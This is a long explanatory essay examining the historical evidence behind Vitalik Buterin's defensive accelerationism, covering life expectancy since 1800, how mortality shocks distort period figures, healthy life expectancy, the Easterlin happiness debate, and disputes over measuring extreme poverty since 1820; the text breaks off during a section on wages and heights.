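# Has technology mostly benefited humanity? The historical evidence behind defensive accelerationism

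## What defensive accelerationism says about the past

Supporters of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, want technology to advance fast, with effort going first to the kinds that protect people and distribute power more widely, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure computers. The name comes from *My techno-optimism*, an essay published on 27 November 2023 by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", meaning that some technologies should move ahead of others. In *d/acc*, a follow-up one year on, Buterin (2025) argued that builders should shift the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect against attack) towards defence without handing more power to central authorities.

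The "acceleration" half of the programme depends on a claim about history, because the case for speeding up technology would be much weaker if technology had so far done more harm than good. Buterin claims that it has done far more good than harm, and that people therefore lose a great deal when it is delayed.

### The manifesto behind the essay

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) appeared six weeks before the essay. Techno-optimism is the belief that technology has made life better on the whole and will continue to, and Andreessen, a venture capitalist, holds it with few reservations. He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources, and technology. Because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he says, only technology can sustain growth. He then lists old problems and the inventions that solved them,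 including starvation and the Green Revolution (the high-yield farming of the mid-twentieth century), darkness and electric light, and pandemics and vaccines. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He calls the combination of markets and invention the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and says it has spiralled upwards for hundreds of years. His list of enemies includes "sustainability", "existential risk" and the precautionary principle.

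Instead of endnotes, Andreessen's manifesto has a list of people to read, including Julian Simon, Matt Ridley, Johan Norberg and Marian Tupy, who all argue that material life keeps improving. The list opens with "Beff Jezos", the online name of a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technological progress in general should go faster, with few exceptions. Buterin is quite sympathetic to this view. He thinks the US drug regulator is far too willing to delay treatments, and cites the slow approval of covid tests and malaria vaccines as evidence. But he disagrees with e/acc about AI and weapons. Enthusiasm for military technology, he writes, seems to require believing that the strongest technological power will reliably be on the right side.

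In a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained the disagreement through three cartoons from his essay. In the accelerationist cartoon, a boy stands on a single road to a bright castle with a bear behind him, so his only possible mistake is going too slowly. In the pessimist's cartoon, the bright castle is behind him and a dark one is ahead. Buterin's own version keeps the bear but forks the road, with one branch leading to each castle. He and Andreessen therefore agree that the past was dangerous, but disagree about how much we can infer from it about the future. That may be why the essay pleased people who agreed on little else. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a campaigning account on AI extinction risk had ever shared approvingly.

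### The case in Buterin's order

Buterin begins with his own opinion polls. He asked people on three social media platforms to suppose that a technology was too dangerous for everyone to have, and to choose between letting one party monopolise it and making the whole world wait ten years. He tried three different monopolists, and delay won by an overwhelming margin every time. This surprised him, and he took it as a sign that people have forgotten how much is lost in a decade of delay. The polls are weak evidence for that. Respondents had to assume the technology was dangerous, and they may have chosen delay more because they distrusted the monopolist than because they didn't mind losing ten years. Changing the monopolist helps only a little, since a voter can distrust all three.

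Buterin then presents his main evidence, a chart of life expectancy from Our World in Data, a free online collection of long-run statistics. It covers eight countries and Africa as a whole from 1900 onwards. Life expectancy climbs steeply in rich and poor regions alike, with dips that Buterin points out during the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. He notes that some people blame technology for wars and totalitarian rule, but on the chart these calamities look small beside the gains. He therefore uses the chart both to show the improvement and to compare it with the disasters, though the way statisticians calculate life expectancy limits that comparison. The chart does not identify what caused the improvement. Buterin credits food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure, and links to background reading on the first three.

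The essay gives poverty one short sentence, with a link to an Our World in Data reconstruction of extreme poverty since 1820. Buterin writes more about everyday convenience, mentioning information that nobody could have looked up twenty years earlier, maps that stop people getting lost, easier ways to call a car, cheaper goods that are less worth stealing, and online shops that give small places the choice found in big cities. He also told 80,000 Hours that saying goodbye to a friend who was moving away used to mean a real goodbye. He offers these as illustrations and doesn't measure them, and almost all of them are benefits from the past few decades.

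Buterin concludes from this that the cost of delaying technology is "incredibly high", but he doesn't calculate it. For a rough estimate, let L(t) be some measure of welfare in year t, such as life expectancy, and suppose that every technology arrives D years late. People in year t then have the welfare of year t − D, so they lose L(t) − L(t − D), which is about D times the yearly rise. If life expectancy were rising by three months a year, a ten-year delay would lower it by two and a half years at every date. This estimate assumes that technology accounts for the whole rise and that the delay affects every technology at once, and both assumptions push it upward. Buterin partly defends the second by writing that sectors depend on one another so heavily that slowing even one of them is risky.

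He also compares the future of biotechnology with the history of computing. Computers filled rooms in 1945, and the people who built them would have thought a world with chips in nearly everything was utopian. If biotechnology advances as much in the next 75 years as computing did in the last 75, an end to ageing and disease may seem less fanciful than it does now. That is a big assumption, and the history of computing doesn't show that biotechnology will advance that much.

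The last part of the case concerns the harm done by pessimism more than the benefits of technology. In *My techno-optimism* Buterin traces China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India to the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which held that rising population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources. He adds that versions of that worry go back to 1798 and have repeatedly proved wrong. This history is why he starts out "very uneasy" about slowing down.

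The essay omits two other familiar trends, the spread of literacy and the long decline of violence. Both belong to the wider optimist literature, especially Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and to Our World in Data, which publishes long series on each. Any fair test should include them, because readers who accept Buterin's conclusion often have them in mind. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen was struck by how heavily the essay relies on Our World in Data. Nielsen admires the website and donates to it, but he observes that such averages are hard to feel until one talks to somebody who has lost a child or had polio. We can call this kind of evidence the aggregate record, meaning long-run worldwide averages, such as life expectancy, taken together as evidence about technology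 as a whole.

### Three claims of different strength

Buterin makes at least three claims about the past, and they need different amounts of evidence.

Buterin's most careful claim about the past accompanies the chart, where he writes that the good massively exceeds the bad "on those axes where we can measure". We can measure length of life and income, but loss of freedom and the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened are much harder to measure. A reader can therefore accept the claim and still think that the unmeasured costs are large. Buterin does not always keep to this limit, and a few lines later he describes the improvements as large whether or not anyone can quantify them.

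Buterin makes a much bolder claim when he turns to AI. He lists earlier technologies that people opposed, including the printing press, telephones, contraception, aeroplanes, guns and social media, and says that "on balance, the pessimists have invariably turned out wrong". This is a claim about each technology individually, so one clear counterexample would refute it, and "invariably" is hard to defend when the list includes guns and social media. Showing that technology has been hugely beneficial overall would not establish the claim, because several technologies could still have done more harm than good. Nielsen's candidates include asbestos, lead and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer). He argues that progress in cases like these consisted of giving a technology up, and that it is a mistake to equate progress in technology with human progress. He doubts that Buterin makes this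 mistake, though he finds it common in some circles.

By January 2025 the wording had changed again. Buterin wrote that, on balance, technology and economic growth "have been massively good for humanity", and that the losses from any delay are hard to overstate. This is the broadest of the three claims, because it adds economic growth and is no longer restricted to measurable things. It is still harder to refute than "invariably", because it allows for any number of bad technologies as long as the good ones outweigh them. Buterin is arguing there against people who would slow technology down or shrink the economy, and he also gives them a reason that doesn't depend on the historical balance. He argues that a slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats on it gets ahead.

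Of the three, the programme needs only something like the 2025 version. Buterin could drop "invariably" tomorrow and lose very little.

### The concessions, and the break with Andreessen

Buterin concedes several points to the other side. Climate change is a major exception to the improving trend and could kill more people than major wars. Modern transport helped make the totalitarian empires of the 1940s possible by letting rulers control places that had once been too far away. The profit motive alone does not lead research in the best directions. And AI may be so unlike earlier inventions that their record is a poor guide to its effects.

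Buterin thinks new technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, but only when people set out to fix them. This condition is his most important concession for the historical argument. The ozone layer began to recover after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals. Decades of public concern about the climate pushed engineers, companies and states to make solar panels cheap. Buterin credits intentional action for these results and explicitly denies that an "inexorable" techno-capital machine produced them. Andreessen also favours deliberate effort, but he wants it to go into speeding up technological development. In his account, technologically advanced societies improve their environment and stagnant ones ruin it, and treaties and regulators appear only as obstacles.

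This difference affects what the aggregate record can support. The improvements it shows took place in a world with clean-air laws, public health departments and arms treaties as well as inventors and markets. If those institutions contributed to the improvements, the record supports the conclusion that technology plus correction has gone well. It gives much less support to the view that technology would have gone equally well without the correction, which Andreessen's argument depends on. Nielsen goes further than Buterin. He writes that voting, civil rights and other social ideas were among the biggest advances in the history of civilisation, and that technology sometimes helped and sometimes hindered them.

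Two essays from late 2026 add to the list of technology's harms. In *Digital minimalism*, Buterin (2026) reports that he has largely stopped using the standard interface of X, formerly Twitter, because its algorithm kept him engaged without informing him or making him feel good, and he urges more people to cut back sharply on social media. This is in some tension with his 2023 position, which listed social media among the technologies whose critics turned out to be wrong, although advising people to use something less is not the same as saying it has done net harm.

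In the other essay, *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues with the blogger Scott Alexander about how people who fear AI should behave towards the companies building it. He mentions in passing what the industrial revolution meant for everyone outside Europe, who faced industrialised opponents in the nineteenth century without being industrialised themselves. The life expectancy chart of 2023 starts in 1900, after much of that had happened. The remark does not contradict the earlier claim, because a world average can rise over the long run while the early gains go to some people and the early losses to others. But it raises the question of who benefited and when, which readers cannot answer from the chart.

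### The argument in steps

Buterin does not number his premises. Asked by 80,000 Hours why anyone should expect a new technology to be beneficial on average, he told listeners to compare the present with 50, 100 and 1,000 years ago and "look at which way the slope is going". A good deal happens between a slope and an expectation, and it helps to write it out:

1. **Trends.** Over the last two centuries people have come to live much longer and fewer of them are very poor. The wider literature adds that more of them can read and fewer die by violence.
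2. **Causes.** Technology produced a large share of this improvement. The claim is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology, or with it arriving later.
3. **Harms subtracted.** The damage that technology did or made possible, including war, pollution and accidents, is much smaller than the gains it produced.
4. **Inference to new technologies.** New technologies resemble the old ones closely enough to share their prospects. They belong to the same reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely something is in a new case.

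The conclusion is that a new technology will probably do more good than harm, and that delaying it will probably cost lives and welfare.

Each step can be false even if the earlier ones are true. Lifespans could have doubled mainly because of schooling and better government, with technology contributing less. Technology could have caused most of the gain but also created dangers, such as nuclear arsenals, that death rates don't yet reflect. The first three steps could all be true of vaccines and tractors and still be weak evidence about a different kind of invention. Buterin himself asks whether AI is more like the printing press or the much rarer cases in which one species displaced another.

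Buterin also treats the conclusion as only a presumption that good reasons can override, and he overrides it for AI and some weapons. Andreessen allows hardly any exceptions, so he needs the inference from past technologies to new ones to hold almost everywhere. Buterin needs it to hold only often enough to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow a technology down.

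## Life expectancy since 1800 and what the chart can and cannot show

Buterin's chart starts in 1900, when life expectancy had barely begun to rise in most of the world. Riley's *A Global Revolution in Life Expectancy* (2015) puts the worldwide average at birth in 1800 at no more than 30 years. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* gives 32 years for 1900 and 73 for 2023, and the United Nations estimate for 1950 is about 46. The UN projects 73.8 years for 2026, which is more than any country had in 1950, when San Marino and Norway had the highest life expectancy at 71.6 years, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026).

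Average life expectancy rose by about 41 years between 1900 and 2023, or four months a year. At that pace, a ten-year delay to all technology would leave life expectancy at most a little over three years lower than it would otherwise have been.

Life expectancy has more than doubled in every region since 1800, but the gains came at different times. In 1900 it was a little over 40 in Europe and a little under 30 in Asia. By 1950 it had reached the low sixties in Europe but only the low forties in Asia, and it was a few years lower in Africa. In 2023 it was about 79 in Europe, 75 in Asia and 64 in Africa. Asia fell further behind Europe in the first half of the twentieth century and then almost caught up, while Africa has closed less of the gap.

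### How far to trust the early figures

Nobody measured world life expectancy in 1800. Riley (2005), in *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001*, estimated it from more than 700 sources on individual countries, and only for selected years. Sweden is one of the few places with good early records, because it founded a statistical office in 1749. *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations* gives Swedish life expectancy in the 1750s as 35.6 years for men and 38.5 for women. The same table has estimates for enslaved people in the early nineteenth century, from about 17 years in Trinidad to about 26 in Grenada. Most of the world's people lived in places with no usable records, so the figure for 1800 could easily be wrong by several years. This hardly affects the argument, because even if the true average was 35, it has since more than doubled.

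Modern figures have gaps too. Countries reported a cause of death to the World Health Organization (WHO) for only about a third of the roughly 61 million people who died in 2023, according to its *World health statistics 2026*. For many poor countries, demographers still have to estimate death rates from censuses, household surveys and models.

### Children and everyone else

Much of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer children dying. In societies as different as ancient Rome, imperial China and medieval England, about a quarter of newborns died in their first year and about half of all children died before the age of 15, according to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019). In Sweden between 1750 and 1780, 40% of children died before 15.

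Some of these estimates come from skeletons and patchy burial records, but birth rates and population growth provide a good independent check. If couples have four children each and all of them survive to become parents, the population doubles every generation. Couples in the past typically had more than four children, yet populations hardly grew, so a large share of children must have died before they could have children of their own. True death rates were probably higher than the estimates, because many infant deaths went unrecorded and small bones decay quickly.

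In 1950 one child in four still died before 15. The figure is now about 4%, ranging from about 0.3% in the safest countries to 15% in Niger. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) puts the under-five death rate about 60% below its 1990 level, but an estimated 4.9 million children under five still died in 2024. The pace of decline has dropped by more than 60% since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026).

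This fall in child deaths would matter even on its own, but it explains only part of the rise in life expectancy, because people who survive early childhood also live longer. In England and Wales, life expectancy at birth was about 42 in 1841. A child who had reached five could expect to live to 55, compared with 82 today (Roser 2020, *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages*). A 50-year-old could expect to live to 71, compared with 83 today.

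Better survival of young children accounts for roughly between a third and a half of the English gain in life expectancy, depending on which death rates are assumed to fall first. If nobody had died before the age of five and later death rates had stayed as they were in 1841, life expectancy at birth would have risen from 42 to 55, which is 13 years out of a total gain of about 40. If the later death rates fall first, saving the young children adds about 19 years, because they then live to 82 on average instead of 55. The share would be larger in places where half of all children used to die. In rich countries, this share has been shrinking. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy has increased at all ages* uses French records to show that in recent decades better survival at older ages has mattered more.

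### From one year's deaths to a life expectancy

All of these figures are period life expectancies. A period life expectancy is the average lifespan of an imagined group who face one year's death rates at every age throughout their lives. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) explains the calculation with 1,000 imaginary babies:

1. Take the death rate for infants in the chosen year, say 5 per 1,000. That leaves 995 babies alive on their first birthday.
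2. Apply the same year's death rate for one-year-olds to those 995, to find how many reach the age of two.
3. Do this for every later age until nobody is left, always using death rates from that single year.
4. Add up all the years that the 1,000 lived and divide by 1,000.

Let μ(x) be the death rate at age x. The share of the group still alive at age a is S(a) = exp(−∫₀ᵃ μ(x) dx), and life expectancy at birth is the area under the curve S(a).

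Death rates change over a real person's life. A baby born in France in 1930 faced the infant death rate of 1930, but at 50 faced the 1980 death rate for 50-year-olds, which was much lower than it had been in 1930. Demographers can also calculate cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of the people born in a given year, but only after nearly all of those people have died. When death rates fall steadily, cohort life expectancy is higher than the period figure. Goldstein and Wachter found that the current period figure in industrialised countries matches the lifespans of people born 40 to 50 years earlier. In ordinary times, then, the chart understates how long newborns will live, which helps Buterin's case a little.

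### What one terrible year does to the figure

A sudden disaster distorts the figure much more. In a toy model where everyone, whatever their age, has a 1 in 70 chance of dying each year, life expectancy is 70 years. Suppose a disaster then kills an extra 3% of people in one year, roughly the share of humanity that the Second World War killed over six years. The risk of death that year is 1/70 + 0.03, or about 0.0443, so life expectancy falls to 1/0.0443, or about 22.6 years. The next year the risk returns to 1 in 70 and life expectancy to 70 years, although the deaths are permanent.

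The figure of 22.6 years would be correct for people who went through the same catastrophe every year of their lives. People who went through it once lost an average of 2.1 years, far less than the 47.4-year fall the chart would show. In this model everyone alive can expect 70 more years, so each of the 3% who die loses 70 years, and 3% of 70 is 2.1.

People's risk of dying varies with age, but this makes less difference than one might think. If everyone normally lived to exactly 70, the same disaster would lower life expectancy to about 29.

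Covid was a much smaller shock with the same pattern. WHO estimates put world life expectancy at 73.4 years in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Naharnet's *Life expectancy almost back to pre-Covid levels, says WHO* (2026) reported that life expectancy fell to 71.5 in 2021. A chart would show a dip and a nearly full recovery, but WHO also estimates that 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023 than earlier trends would predict, about three times the number of reported Covid deaths.

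Goldstein and Lee (2020), in *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, estimated the effect of a million Covid deaths in one year in the United States. Period life expectancy would fall by 2.94 years, to its 1995 level. The victims would lose an average of 11.7 years each, or 11.7 million years in total. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly 14.9 billion years the whole population had left to live, or about 13 days per American. Rousson and Locatelli (2022), in *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality*, later did a similar calculation using actual 2020 deaths in twelve European countries. In the eight countries with a clear loss, men lost between 2.7 days (Sweden) and 8.7 days (Lithuania) on average.

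Cohort figures support the same conclusion. *How period life expectancy can distort our interpretation of mortality crises* (2025) compares period and cohort life expectancy in six countries. In Mexico, the worst case, the pandemic cut period life expectancy by 70 months but cohort life expectancy by at most four months, even assuming the damage lasts.

The size of a dip is meaningful as a measure of the years of life lost by the people who died. *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks* (Heuveline, 2023) shows that the fall equals the average lifespan lost per death that year, after an adjustment for the ages in the population. This holds in the toy model, where about 68% of the deaths in the terrible year are extra deaths that each cut a life short by 70 years, so the average loss per death is about 47.4 years. A headline saying that a pandemic "wiped out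 a decade of progress" therefore describes that year's death rates correctly, but not how long the survivors can expect to live.

### The calamities against the trend

Buterin compares the depth of the chart's dips with the height of its overall rise, which is a poor way to weigh the century's calamities against its improvements. The dips greatly overstate what the average person lost, and they disappear after a year or two.

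Counting years of life is fairer. Suppose again that a disaster kills 3% of the world's people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The loss averages about 1.2 years for every person alive at the time. A baby born in 2023 has a life expectancy 41 years higher than one born in 1900, and billions of people born in between shared part of that gain. Even several disasters of this size would not come close to cancelling it. By this measure Buterin is right about the past century, although the chart alone could not have established that. The count omits grief, injury, hunger and fear among survivors.

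The size of a dip in life expectancy also depends on the ages of the victims. *Mortality in Switzerland in 2021* reports that excess deaths in Switzerland were about three times as high in the 1918 influenza as in 2020 with Covid, but that the fall in life expectancy was about ten times as large, because the influenza mostly killed young people and Covid mostly killed people over 70. A reader can't tell from the line whether a deep dip came from many deaths or from the deaths of many young people.

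Some disasters hardly appear. Before 1950, the series for many countries has values only every five or ten years, and the line for Africa joins a handful of estimates, so a one-year famine can fall between two points. The data can also exaggerate a drop. In Our World in Data's series, life expectancy in the Central African Republic is 14.7 years in 2009 and 18.8 in 2022, but about 50 in the years before and after each. Surveys had pointed to years of high mortality, and the UN assigned the extra deaths to the years when the surveys took place.

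The chart is much better at showing slow disasters than sudden ones. AIDS lowered the line for many years because it kept death rates high in sub-Saharan Africa. Harm to a disaster's survivors also shows up eventually, but only faintly. People born in England and Wales during the 1918 influenza pandemic had a higher risk of death throughout their lives than people born just before or after it.

A disaster that killed everyone would end the chart without lowering any earlier point. Until then, a world heading for extinction could have exactly the same chart as a safe one. A rising line is therefore very weak evidence about the risk of such a disaster, which matters a good deal for new technologies.

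### Where the rise has slowed

Buterin also calls the improvement an "unending march". The phrase fits the world as a whole quite well, since life expectancy is higher than in 1950 in all 237 countries and territories in Voronoi's ranking. It fits individual countries less well. In the United Kingdom, death rates fell by an average of 26 deaths per 100,000 people a year in the 2000s, but by just under 2 a year after 2011, according to The Health Foundation's *Mortality and life expectancy trends in the UK* (2019).

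The United States is a more awkward case. It is among the world's most technologically advanced countries, but having the latest technology evidently isn't enough to keep life expectancy rising. The UN projects US life expectancy in 2026 at 79.8 years, which ranks 64th, behind Chile, Costa Rica and Albania. The country's gain since 1950 is the sixth-smallest of all. A high starting point explains part of that, but not why poorer countries have overtaken it. The Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project on death and illness, found that deaths among adolescents and young adults in North and South America have risen, mainly because of suicide, drugs and alcohol (Daily Sabah, *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*).

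### Years in ill health

A longer life is worth less if the extra years are miserable. Healthy life expectancy is meant to account for illness by weighting each year of life. A year in full health counts as one, and a year with a serious disease or disability counts as a fraction. The fractions come from surveys about how bad different conditions are, so the result depends on judgement in a way that ordinary life expectancy does not.

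WHO estimates that life expectancy in 2023 was 73.3 years, of which 62.8 were healthy. The 10.5-year gap was slightly larger than in 2019 because healthy life expectancy was still 0.4 years below its pre-pandemic level. Dementia rose from the nineteenth most common cause of death in 2000 to the fifth in 2023, partly because more people now live long enough to develop it. Between 2019 and 2023, the age-adjusted rate of healthy life lost to depression rose by about 20%, and the rate for anxiety by nearly 45%.

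Even so, most of the long-run gain must be healthy years. Healthy life expectancy can't be higher than life expectancy, so it was at most 32 years in 1900. It is now 62.8. By WHO's weighting, at least 31 of the 41 years gained since 1900 are therefore healthy, or about three quarters. The true share is probably higher, since people in 1900 were often ill.

### Whether people are more satisfied with their lives

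People could be healthier and live longer without liking their lives any better. Researchers usually measure life satisfaction by asking people about it, for example by having them place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Nobody ran such surveys in 1800 or 1900, and the longest series begins in the United States in the 1940s, so we can't chart satisfaction over the same period as life expectancy.

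The best-known finding comes from *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), in which the economist Richard Easterlin reported that rich Americans were happier than poor ones, but that Americans on average had become no happier since the 1940s, although their incomes had grown a great deal. He suggested that people compare themselves with those around them, so a higher income makes a person happier only if other people's incomes don't rise as much.

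Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using data from many more countries. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income is associated with about the same rise in satisfaction in poor countries as in rich ones. They also found that satisfaction had risen with economic growth in much of Europe, and in Japan once they allowed for changes in the survey questions. They agreed that the United States had not become happier.

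Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020) that the critics had mistaken two other patterns for evidence that long-run growth raises satisfaction: people are more satisfied in rich countries than in poor ones, and in booms than in slumps. Over periods long enough to cover both booms and slumps, they found no significant link between how fast a country's income grows and how fast its satisfaction rises. In China, their most striking case, output per person grew at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010, but people surveyed were no more satisfied at the end than at the beginning.

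Economists have not settled the dispute. They disagree largely about how many years count as the long run, and about whether to include countries such as Russia, where the end of communism made incomes and satisfaction collapse and recover together. The ladder also stops at 10, while income can grow without limit, and people whose lives improve may come to expect more of a 10. Flat scores could therefore mean that life has not improved or that people have raised their standards, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

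The debate also concerns income among people who are alive to answer surveys. Average satisfaction leaves out children who died at two, so it misses most of what the fall in child mortality achieved. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven proposed multiplying life expectancy by average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If people in 1900 would have rated their satisfaction 6 out of 10 and people today gave the same answer, the combined figure would still rise from about 19 to about 44 because lives are so much longer. If Easterlin is right, that mainly weakens the case based on Buterin's examples of convenience, such as online maps and easier shopping, which people may simply get used to, and leaves the argument from survival largely intact.

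## Poverty and literacy since 1820

Figures for poverty are much less reliable than those for life expectancy. By 1820, parish clerks had long recorded deaths, but no official recorded what the average family earned and ate. Researchers have to reconstruct this information and choose a threshold for extreme poverty. Some use a fixed number of dollars a day, and others use the cost of a basic basket of goods.

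### Dollars a day or a basket of goods

The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, sets the dollar poverty line and produces the poverty count that the United Nations uses for its targets. In 1990, researchers noticed that the official poverty lines of six very poor countries were all about $1 per person per day. The Bank has updated that line ever since. It uses "international dollars", which statisticians adjust for local prices so that a dollar buys roughly the same amount in every country. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the current line is $3.00, rounded from Burkina Faso's $3.04, the median of the national lines of 23 low-income countries.

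The Bank counts the people below this line with household surveys, but its series begins in 1981. In *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002), Bourguignon and Morrisson made the classic estimates for earlier dates. They divided the world into 33 countries and groups of countries and took each one's GDP per person from the economic historian Angus Maddison. They then split each population into eleven income groups and counted everyone in the groups that fell below the line. Where they had no figures on inequality, they used those of a similar country. They estimated that 84% of the world's people, or 887 million, lived in extreme poverty in 1820. By 1910 the share had fallen to 66%, but population growth had raised the number to 1.13 billion.

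The economic historian Robert Allen proposed the alternative in *Absolute Poverty* (2017). He calculates the cheapest way to buy what a body needs. If food i costs pᵢ and a person eats the quantity qᵢ, a computer finds the quantities that minimize the total cost, Σ pᵢqᵢ, while still supplying enough of each required nutrient. Allen then adds the cost of housing, clothing and fuel.

*Absolute Poverty* compares four diets. The smallest provides only 1,700 calories a day. The next provides 2,100 calories, with 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat, but people living on it would lack many nutrients. The paper therefore uses a third diet, which adds iron and several vitamins. This standard is easier to understand than $3 a day, and it follows the prices of things poor people buy. The paper reports that it also gave much higher poverty rates than the World Bank's line at the time, especially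 in Asia.

Moatsos (2021), in *Global extreme poverty*, applies a version of Allen's method to almost every country since 1820. His food prices come from a survey that the International Labour Organization ran every October from 1924 to 2008, which at first covered countries with 14% of the world's people. For years outside that period, he assumes food prices moved with general consumer prices. Where he has no consumer price index, he fills the gap from other years or neighbouring countries. He gives his 1820 and 1870 figures for every region the lowest of four quality grades.

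Moatsos also relies on national income statistics to estimate what people earned before there were surveys. His basket improves the poverty line, but his estimates of early incomes are therefore about as uncertain as Bourguignon and Morrisson's.

The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number of people below the $3 line at 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, extended the Bank's series back to 1950 by making strong assumptions about how economic growth reached the poor. Where a source gives only the share of people in poverty or only the number, the other figure in the table is calculated using world populations of 2.5 billion in 1950 and 5.3 billion in 1990.

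| Year | Dollars a day | Source of the dollar estimate | Basic basket, from Moatsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 84%, 887 million | Bourguignon and Morrisson | 76%, 757 million |
| 1950 | about 60%, 1.5 billion | Mahler | 50–60%, 1.3–1.5 billion |
| 1990 | about 43%, 2.3 billion | World Bank | 30–40%, 1.6–2 billion |
| Latest | about 10%, 811 million (2026) | World Bank | 10%, 764 million (2018) |

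The dollar column combines two different poverty lines, so only the last three rows are strictly comparable. Both methods still show the share of people in extreme poverty falling from around four fifths to one tenth. Both also show about as many extremely poor people now as in 1820, though the world's population is nearly eight times as large. By Moatsos's figures, the number of people who were not extremely poor rose from about 240 million to almost 7 billion.

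Poverty fell slowly for most of that time. In the basket series, the poverty rate took 135 years to drop from 76% to below 50%, then 46 years to halve, and only 13 more to halve again.

### How a new line added 277 million poor people

In June 2025 the World Bank's estimate of extreme poverty jumped by 125 million, although nobody had become poorer. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the causes using figures for 2024:

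1. The old line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. American prices, which set the value of an international dollar, rose by about 11% between 2017 and 2021, so a line with the same buying power would be $2.38 in 2021 prices.
2. The Bank's new income data show about 540 million people below $2.38. That is about a fifth fewer than the Bank had previously estimated, because new surveys and prices showed the poor to be better off than anyone had thought.
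3. The Bank set the line at $3.00 instead, and 817 million people are below that.

The last step alone added 277 million people. The line rose so much mainly because several low-income countries improved their surveys, found that households consumed more than earlier surveys had recorded, and raised their own poverty lines to match.

A higher poverty line changes the level of measured poverty much more than its trend. The World Bank raised its figure for 1990 by six percentage points and its figure for 2022 by only one and a half, so progress since 1990 now looks slightly faster. Estimates for a single country can change substantially. In *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (The India Forum, 2025), Moatsos points out that the Bank's poverty rate for India in 2011 was 22.8%, then 16.2%, then 27.1% with successive rounds of price data. All three rates describe the same people in the same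 year, and they differ partly because the Bank changed how it handles Indian surveys.

Progress has been less encouraging when measured against a much higher poverty line. About 3.7 billion people lived on less than $8.30 a day in 1990, and about as many do today. Their share of the world's population fell from roughly 70% to 45%, which is still a large improvement, but their number didn't fall because the population grew.

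### The argument over the nineteenth century

Steven Pinker and Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, see the series as evidence of a long escape from the poverty in which most people had always lived. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker writes that "industrial capitalism launched the Great Escape from universal poverty in the 19th century". Roser, who focuses more on growth than on capitalism, argues on his site that deep poverty was the normal human condition and that prosperity is what needs explaining.

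The anthropologist Jason Hickel criticized this reading in early 2019, after Bill Gates shared a chart of the decline on Twitter. In a reply that Resilience published, Hickel objected that the chart combined two kinds of data that measure different things. The figures since 1981 come from surveys that count home-grown food, gifts and hunting, but the earlier ones come from Maddison's GDP estimates, which he never meant as a measure of poverty.

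Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, develop the objection that GDP poorly measures what people get without buying it, such as food from their own fields or firewood from common land. If a landowner fences off a forest and sells the timber, GDP rises, but the villagers who used the forest become poorer.

Statistics that leave out non-market income could greatly overstate poverty. Suppose people in a colony consume $3 a day on average, $2 from markets and $1 from common land, and the statistics record only the $2. Economists often assume that incomes follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of rich people. With average income m, a poverty line z and a spread of σ, the share of poor people is Φ((ln(z/m) + σ²/2)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a line of $1.90 and moderate inequality (σ = 0.74), the statistics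 would put 62% of people in extreme poverty, when the true share was 40%.

Now suppose the colonial government seizes the common land and people instead work for wages of $2.40 a day. The true and recorded poverty rates both become 52%. Poverty has risen by 12 points, but the recorded rate has fallen by 10.

Sullivan and Hickel think something like this happened across much of the world. Indian GDP per person rose by 27% between 1870 and 1921, while famines under British rule killed tens of millions of people and life expectancy fell by about a fifth. In the Philippines under Spanish rule, GDP per person rose by more than 15% between 1820 and 1902, while parish records showed rising mortality. The Indian example is weaker than it looks because it ends just after the 1918 influenza, which hit India exceptionally hard, and period life expectancy exaggerates such shocks. Even so, the GDP figures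 do not reflect the famines.

They also object to starting the chart in 1820. They date the capitalist world economy from around 1500, so in their view the chart omits three centuries of conquest, slavery and enclosure, and makes the poverty of 1820 look natural.

### Wages, heights and deaths

To avoid relying on GDP, Sullivan and Hickel collected data on wages, human height and mortality from Europe, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and China. They measure wages with a "welfare ratio" of 250w/(4b), where w is an unskilled labourer's daily wage and b is the cost of a year's basic basket for one person. The ratio equals one when 250 days of work earn just enough to support a family of four.

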